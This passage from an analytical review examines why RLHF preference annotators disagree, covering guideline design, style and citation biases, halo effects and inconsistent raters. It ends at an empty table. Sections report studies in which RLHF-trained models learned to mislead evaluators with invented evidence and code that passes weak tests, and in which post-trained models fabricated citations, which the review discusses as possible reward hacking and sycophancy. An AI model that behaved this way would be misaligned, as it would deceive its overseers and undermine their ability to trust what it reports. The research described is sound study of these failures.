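### Which disagreements count as departures

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why preference annotators disagree. It uses individual annotators' labels from two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators, who could also call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators, who rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two ratings, treating one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

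"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

If every pair had one right label, at least one of the four labels on each diverging MultiPref pair would be wrong, so at least 10% of all labels in the dataset would be wrong. To test that assumption, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence in four classes. The table shows the share of diverging pairs in which they found each cause. The shares add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The last column shows whether each cause meets the definition of a departure.

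| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Does either label depart from the guideline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% | Only if the guideline favours one reading |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Only if there is a rule on length |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Only if there is a rule on format |
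| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Only if the guideline describes the intended reader |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | No |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Yes, if a written policy covers the request |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Yes, if the model could have done the task |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Yes, if a written policy covers the request |
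| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Only if there is a rule on how to refuse |
| Errors | False, broken or nonsensical content | 14% | 24% | Usually |

Some of the examples have no right label. One prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the annotators preferred different poems. Another tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model describes itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Either choice is reasonable unless the guidelines say that role-play should be literal.

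Verbosity, the most common cause, is less clear-cut, because the same preference can be legitimate in one project and a departure in another. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one annotator may like a 356-word answer and another a 53-word one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat this as a difference in taste. But an annotator who chose an answer for its length alone would be departing from the HelpSteer3-Preference guideline, under which length should in most cases have no direct effect.

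Refusals depend even more on the company's policy. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. Annotators may sincerely disagree, but a company that has decided how its model should respond needs labels that follow that decision. Safety refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

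The workshop abstract of *Diverging Preferences* calls the last class "genuine errors". Even in this class, two annotators may both notice a false statement but disagree about how much it matters. If their guideline ranks accuracy first, as many do, one annotator has probably departed from it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a reason for a disagreement, even if one of the annotators simply clicked the wrong button. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with chance-corrected scores of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The study shows that many disputed pairs offer a sensible reason to choose either answer,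 but not how often annotators chose for that reason.

### Asking for an opinion or for a standard

Whether a difference in taste is a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one standard, which the guideline sets out. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its content policy.

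Descriptive labelling has no reference label, so annotators can make slips but can't depart from a standard. In prescriptive labelling, a disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate, so the project has something to fix. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a project doesn't choose between the two approaches, its labels will neither reflect people's opinions properly nor follow a consistent standard. Anthropic's 2022 dataset is arguably an example, because the company let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions but then trained a single reward model on their labels.

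Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators:

| Question | Further instructions | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

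The detailed guideline made a very large difference, but the study detected no effect from the short definition. Annotators who had only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions. They apparently used their own standards because the definition gave them so little guidance.

This is good evidence that a detailed guideline can replace much of the annotators' personal judgment. It also limits Razeghi's argument, because although no guideline can settle every case, as Röttger and colleagues accept, the number of unsettled cases depends heavily on how the guideline is written. Two things make the result hard to apply directly to preference labels. Deciding whether one short post is hateful is simpler than weighing two long answers on several criteria. And the experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the annotators applied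 the guideline as intended.

### Asking about facts or about violations

Even with the same rule, the form of the question can change the label. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes for dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in school meals.

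One group of participants, who did not know about the rule, saw an item, such as a photograph of a meal, and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant ticked any feature. Another group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each condition.

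Participants were less likely to find a violation when asked about one directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two methods gave significantly different results on 37.8% of items. That figure rose to 63.3% for meals on which at least a fifth of the participants in the features group had disagreed with the rest.

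Part of the gap might come from errors adding up across features. If people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, they will tick at least one of three features about 14% of the time, and one is enough for a violation. But participants who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Missing context doesn't fully explain the gap either, because it remained when the researchers told people in the features group that, for instance, the clothes were for an office or school. It also made no difference whether people judged the violation before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

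Balagopalan and colleagues hypothesize that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Wrongly finding a violation accuses someone of breaking a rule, unlike a factual mistake such as misjudging the sugar in a meal. The hypothesis may not fully apply to language models, since an annotator who marks down a model's answer isn't accusing a person.

If the effect does carry over, overall verdicts could produce more lenient labels than rubrics. With a rubric, annotators answer factual questions, such as whether an answer contains medical advice and whether it omits a warning, and the project then works out by formula whether the answer breaks the rule. For an overall verdict, annotators judge directly whether the answer breaks the rule on medical advice. Neither set of labels would be wrong in itself, but an audit that used one method to check labels collected with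 the other would report departures caused by the difference in questions.

The difference also affected models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues tested how well image and text classifiers predicted direct verdicts about violations. Training the classifiers on feature-based labels instead of direct verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise, and made them wrongly report more violations.

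Balagopalan and colleagues also use "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. They take it to mean asking about features, so they class even Röttger and colleagues' detailed hate speech guideline as descriptive. This seems debatable, since asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to asking whether it breaks a rule.

### What annotators pick up from wording and examples

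More recent experiments have used language models as annotators and varied the instructions while keeping the items fixed. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compares models given only a minimal task description with models also given the original guideline written for people. The guideline substantially improved performance for every model and dataset tested. This fits the hate speech result, although this experiment measured task performance rather than agreement between annotators.

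Rewording an instruction can change annotations even when its meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several equivalent wordings of one annotation prompt for an LLM. Using synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses differed from the other wordings by 8 to 28 points. Survey researchers have long known that wording also affects people's answers, but the effects on human annotators may not be the same size.

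Guideline writers often add worked examples to make a guideline clearer, but the examples can also bias annotators. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding tests with questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions shared one simple word pattern, and 60.5% of the crowdworkers' questions followed it. In one dataset about how long events last, every example began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the resulting questions, although "for how much time" would have worked equally well.

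When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns became much less frequent, which suggests that the tasks alone don't explain them. Adding more examples doesn't reliably prevent the patterns, because crowdworkers exaggerated them most in datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples instead, for instance by showing each annotator a different random sample.

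Preference annotators choose between answers rather than write them, so they can't copy a phrase in this way, but they could still learn the wrong lesson from examples. If the longer answer wins in most of a guideline's examples, annotators may come to favour length despite written instructions to ignore it. Parmar and colleagues did not test this, but a company could check its own guideline for such patterns before labelling starts.

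## How style and overall impression override the written criteria

Annotators also depart from clear criteria. A rule against factual errors needs little interpretation, but applying it can mean looking up a dozen claims. An annotator with a few minutes per comparison may instead judge accuracy from easier cues, such as how confident the answer sounds, how long it is or whether it cites sources. Annotators can also score every criterion from one overall impression of the answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. Both habits can cause systematic departures from the criteria.

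### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confidence by changing the style of answers without telling annotators. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use technical terms, or to write as if for a child. They gave no style instruction for the rest.

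One group of crowdworkers gave 1,500 answers an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group marked which errors each answer contained, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The question about factual errors explicitly asked about accuracy in absolute terms, so tone should have made no difference. But the style instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers carefully labelled 300 answers themselves as a reference.

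Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than answers with no style instruction, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Complexity had less effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with an answer's complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers. But the crowdworkers wrongly judged both complex and assertive answers to be less repetitive.

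The reference labels are the weak point, because the researchers knew what they were testing and the 300 answers were spread over five styles, with only about 60 each. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but including them did not significantly change the conclusions.

Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with the overall scores, at 0.68. This is harder to interpret, since good answers may sound more assertive. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. These annotators could use whatever criteria they thought important, so they weren't breaking a rule. But a company that ranks accuracy first shouldn't expect annotators to do the same when they choose their own criteria.

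### Length, formatting and citations

Much of the evidence on other cues comes from public websites where users vote between two models' answers without guidelines. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winners were also more likely to contain bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and to have an affirmative tone. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these figures alone don't show that voters made mistakes.

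Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

Citations make a better test than length, because a source either supports a claim or doesn't. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on models that can search the web. In a statistical model of the votes, where a higher coefficient means a greater boost to an answer's chances of winning, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of citations without checking what the sources said.

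Researchers did better in *SciArena*, where they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claim. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. Expertise probably makes checking easier, since someone who knows a paper can often tell whether it supports a claim without opening it. The questions and models differed too, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

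*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a similar pattern in the ResearchQA dataset. People preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations, and they penalised answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without leaving the page, but they usually have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant. Even so, a difference in length shifted the win rate by 21.4%.

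Experts still miss a lot when checking is laborious. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers with PhD-level expertise checked claims in long AI-written reports on topics they had published on. They chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but their accuracy was 60.8%.

Paid annotators aren't always biased towards length. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's annotators rated both helpfulness and verbosity. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the dataset's predecessor. The correlation between helpfulness and actual length was 0.08.

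Wang, Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that wordiness influenced their annotators less than before. That seems plausible, as they had added more annotators per answer and stricter quality control. But the correlations pool answers to thousands of different prompts, so they could hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is what matters for a preference label.

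### Learning to persuade

If annotators reward answers that merely look right, training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on two tasks. A model wrote a program in one task, and in the other it chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice.

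The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned bonuses for being right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), far more than most people can read in three minutes.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

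| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers as the untrained models', so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. On the passages, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. On the programming task, the trained model's code was harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests. They wrote a few simple ones, and the model's faulty programs often passed them all.

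The cause of the persuasiveness is disputed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports major bugs in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to find the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded. In the programming task, the software also cut off about a third of the prompts.

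Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups, using full passages and a newer model. They didn't repeat the human study. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text was an important part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

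The original ratings are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept well-argued wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. A reward model that never sees the passage can't check an answer against it, whereas real annotators usually check some facts. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

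Agreeing with users' opinions is another way to please them without being right. An annotator who shares a user's misconception has little reason to check an answer that confirms it. Hosking and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for flattery. But direct evidence from human judgments is limited. Wen and colleagues point out that the human part of that study used answers from a model explicitly told to deceive people. That part shows that people can fall for such answers, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary preference labels reward them.

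Invented citations may be a more recent example of the same problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. Some versions had only been trained to predict text, while others had then been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The post-trained versions fabricated far more citations overall. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained versions than in the others.

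Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations and did not check whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time because that output had more citations. However, no people judged the answers, and the models may have been following an instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure) is possible but unproven here.

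### One impression for every criterion

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". For example, an annotator who finds an answer charming might also rate it as accurate and well organised.

Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so correlated scores alone don't prove a halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of essay scoring, Sunkavalli (2026) defines halo as the correlation between a rater's scores that the true qualities of the work don't explain. Measuring it therefore requires estimating those qualities, or running an experiment that changes one and leaves the others alone.

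Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some answers that the same model had written for a different request. A recipe shown in response to a question about bicycle repair is irrelevant, but it is just as accurate as before. Annotators marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, neither of which depends on the request.

The researchers suspect that annotators first decided an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because annotators rated the mismatched answer lower over 97% of the time. But their reports of repetition, refusals and bad formatting stayed about the same. Those faults are easy to see, which suggests that a general impression has the most influence where checking is hardest.

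### Correctness ratings in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 may show a halo effect on a much larger scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several automated graders the same criteria for nine sets of human ratings, including a sample from HelpSteer2, and looked at where the graders and people disagreed. Their version of the correctness criterion asks for all pertinent facts and no factual errors. But across 90 HelpSteer2 answers, the human correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness.

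Most graders agreed poorly with HelpSteer2's human ratings of correctness, with weighted kappas of 0.16 to 0.30. They agreed better on verbosity, which anyone can judge by looking at the answer, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.69. Another grader, Perplexity's Decider, reached 0.49 on correctness, but its training data included HelpSteer2's labels. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the human correctness ratings partly reflect how helpful an answer seemed overall.

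Wang, Dong and colleagues had already reported this correlation, at 0.943 for the full dataset of more than 21,000 answers, but they explain it differently. They say that almost all the answers were coherent, so accuracy became the main thing that separated helpful answers from unhelpful ones.

A third explanation is at least as likely, which is that annotators who gave an answer low marks for both correctness and helpfulness were following the original guideline. Rao and Callison-Burch paraphrased the criterion, which annotators saw as "Correctness/Completeness". To earn full marks, an answer had to be accurate and had to complete any task the prompt set. An answer that attempted the wrong task scored zero. An accurate answer to the wrong question should therefore have scored badly on both correctness and helpfulness.

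A rough calculation suggests that overlapping criteria aren't the whole story. After filtering, agreement between annotators was about 0.79 for both qualities. If this is treated as the reliability of one annotator's rating, the reliability of an average of three is

(3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

If correctness and helpfulness were exactly the same quality, and annotators' errors on the two ratings were independent, the average ratings would have a correlation of about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so annotators who misjudged one quality probably tended to misjudge the other in the same direction.

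Even this doesn't establish a halo effect. An annotator who overlooks a false claim will overrate both the correctness and the helpfulness of an answer, without letting either rating influence the other. The margin is also small, and the filtering may have distorted the agreement figures. A better test would have different people rate correctness and helpfulness. The correlation could fall simply because two people may miss different errors, but if it fell by more than that could explain, a halo effect would probably be the reason.

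Rao and Callison-Burch list other places where ratings seem to follow unwritten habits:

- **Factual accuracy of long answers.** The top level was for entirely accurate answers that a reader could rely on as a trusted source. Raters gave it to 50 of 120 answers, including one that said an SD card doesn't need a power supply. One automated grader gave it to 12 of 118.
- **Use of a supplied fact.** Raters judged whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a fact it had been given. In 18 cases there was no fact, but the raters' majority verdict was a pass every time.
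- **Understandability.** The criterion said to ignore whether a reply was otherwise well formed. Raters still failed replies that contradicted themselves.
- **Depth of conversation.** Raters appear to have judged depth by what they expected of a chatbot, and were more generous than the graders.

Only the first of these looks much like raters relying on a surface cue. The others could be sensible ways to handle an awkward question, or the raters' original instructions might have called for them. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the wording of those instructions for only one of the nine sets, a collection of student essays, and describe their account as exploratory.

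### When style is part of quality

One objection to much of this evidence is that people are right to care about style. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and the HelpSteer3-Preference guideline gives credit for formatting that helps the reader. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated a person's and an AI's comments on a text as about equally accurate, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments and 23.4% the person's. The paper attributes this to style and structure. If that explanation is correct, there is nothing wrong with the participants' choice.

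I think the objection holds for overall preferences, unless the guideline says otherwise. It fails for narrow criteria such as accuracy, because a confident tone may make an answer more pleasant to read but doesn't make it more accurate.

A more careful version of the objection is that style is a useful clue to accuracy, because people who know a subject often write about it fluently and annotators can't check everything. Hosking and colleagues found some support for this, since more complex answers contained fewer factual errors. Cautious answers also contained fewer errors, but their style misled annotators. Style may also become a less reliable clue once a model trains on the resulting labels, because the model can learn to sound knowledgeable without becoming more accurate.

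To separate these possibilities, a study has to change an answer's style without changing its content. Hosking and colleagues didn't quite manage this, because their style instructions also changed what the models said. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues came closer by removing one feature, such as bold text, and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, but they tested only language models and reward models on these pairs, not people.

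Testing the effect of style also requires checking that the two answers have the same content. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), annotators checked whether adding citations to an answer had introduced new facts or changed any name, date, number or final conclusion. Without such checks, a preference for the version with citations might be a reasonable preference for more information.

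A good test would use accurate and inaccurate versions of the same answer, each written in both a confident and a cautious style. Separate groups of annotators would rate either accuracy alone or overall quality, under the same guideline and time limit. If the confident style changed the accuracy ratings, annotators would be departing from the guideline. If it changed only the overall ratings, whether they were departing from it would depend on the guideline's instructions on style. Each experiment above covers part of this design, but none tests paid annotators working under a company's detailed guideline.

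## Inconsistent, careless and dishonest labelling

Some annotators are less predictable than those who always prefer the longer answer. They judge the same two answers twice, a few days apart, and pick a different one each time. If the guideline settles which answer is better, one of those labels departs from it. The annotator may have had no real opinion or may not have read the answers properly, and it is hard to tell which from the labels alone.

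### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues, who also pointed out that annotators read "helpful" in different ways, draw on survey research to argue that annotators sometimes state a preference when they have none. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types.

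| Type | What produces the response | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but the task demands an answer | Very different scores for the same item on different days |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores that change when the wording changes |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or scale, or isn't reading | Scores that make no sense, or choices that depend on which answer comes first |
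| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | The same verdict over time and across wordings, in line with verdicts on related items |

A project can test annotators' consistency by showing them the same item again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, or comparing their judgments on items that involve the same value. For two-way choices, the consistency score is the share of repeated items that get the same label, and an annotator who scores about 50% is doing no better than guessing. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues treat ratings within 15 points of each other as the same.

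One recommendation for routine projects is to repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and to collect 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats can identify an annotator who is close to guessing, but they are too few to rank the others. With 20 repeats, the estimate for an annotator whose true consistency is 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

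### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repeat test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers during conversations. They found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

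The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The constructed preferences include a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one annotator scored 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. In one of the measurement artifacts, the model only repeated the user's prompt, and the annotator scored it 47 one time and 1 another.

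These proportions don't show how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. The classification also depends heavily on their judgment. They treated large swings on greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them, so it is not very informative that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were put in that category. They also matched the prompt, answer and model, but apparently not the rest of the conversation. A greeting that opens a conversation well may deserve a lower score if the user has already said hello twice.

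Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure is much less convincing, because they selected the pairs by how similar the prompts were. Of the 136 conflicting pairs they started with, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, annotators gave different scores to different answers, as they should if one answer was better. The overall conflict rate is also uncertain. It is 19.9% of 683 pairs in the main results but 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, and the paper doesn't clearly explain the difference.

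### The same request, reworded

PluriHarms, the second dataset, contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful requests are, on a scale from 0 to 100. No annotator rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar requests. They found only seven pairs using a fairly loose similarity threshold of 0.70, where 1 means identical. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in each of the other four, one request was more harmful than the other.

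On the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of annotators' ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The three pairs behaved quite differently:

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
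|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many annotators changed their ratings of the app request considerably, but in opposite directions, so the average hardly moved and the changes look like random error. For the reactor request, the second wording shifted ratings systematically, lowering the average by 15 points.

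The wordings may not be equivalent. The first app prompt is about how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", whereas the second is a request for "detailed steps" with no such assurance. For another pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought a stated wish to avoid harm should lower the rating. The first reactor prompt also sounds more like sabotage, because its goal is to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, whereas the goal in the second is to maximise power. Some of the 16.7% may therefore be reasonable reactions to small differences in meaning.

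Some ratings of the non-equivalent pairs are harder to defend. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the supposedly milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. One annotator, who may have misread the scale, gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version that asked for a description of the animal's injuries.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

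Removing the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the average ratings, which would have stayed roughly the same if inconsistency were just random error. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. They then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

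Both numbers probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flip when only consistent annotators vote and 11 flip when only inconsistent ones do. Together these make 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the 18.6% figure comes from that sum, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of prompts.

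A bigger problem is that the researchers measured inconsistency by how much each annotator's ratings varied across all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than by using repeated or reworded items. They divided this variation by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. An annotator who gives 100 to everything that mentions self-harm will tend to have a lower ratio than one who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods, although the second is arguably more careful. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since annotators who rate everything on a harmful theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

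These prompts also have no reference labels, so the study can't show whether the flipped verdicts were better or worse than the originals. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve one.

The results give a reason to doubt that a few bad annotators cause the problem. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of unreliable people, and they varied more between themes than between annotators. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

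### A repeat test on preference labels

PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores for single items, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test that is closer to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

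When annotators judged the same comparisons twice, they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better", but there were so few comparisons that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded slight preferences from the data they used to train and test their reward model.

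The 68% is low, given that people were judging answers to their own questions. Some of the mismatches may not have been reversals, because participants could also say the answers were about the same. Participants also had no detailed guideline and were asked only which answer they would rather receive. Even so, the result suggests that people often disagree with themselves. If so, much of the disagreement between annotators at OpenAI, who agreed roughly 73% of the time, may have nothing to do with differences in their values or in how they read the guideline.

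### No opinion or no attention

An annotator who gives the same greeting 10 one day and 100 the next may be careless, or may have read it and have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain such inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content, which wouldn't happen if annotators were simply disengaged.

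This reply is only partly convincing. The paper gives no figures for annotators who passed the checks, and passing an occasional check doesn't prove that someone read every item. Attention may also vary with content, as people might well skim a greeting but read a question about politics. The pattern in the reactor ratings is better evidence, because carelessness alone would not usually push the average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they can't observe what annotators were thinking and that different causes can produce the same ratings.

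For a company with a detailed guideline, the distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. If the guideline specifies how to score greetings, annotators don't need a personal opinion about them, but no guideline helps annotators who don't have time to read the answers.

### Time, pay and training

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) is the fullest recent account of annotators' working conditions in the US. It combines a survey of 160 workers with 15 interviews from the spring and summer of 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, produced the report with TechEquity, an advocacy organisation. The union campaigns for better pay for some of the workers the report describes.

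The 160 respondents were recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The sample also includes search raters, content moderators and writers as well as people who judge chatbots' answers. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for preference annotators in general.

| Topic | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
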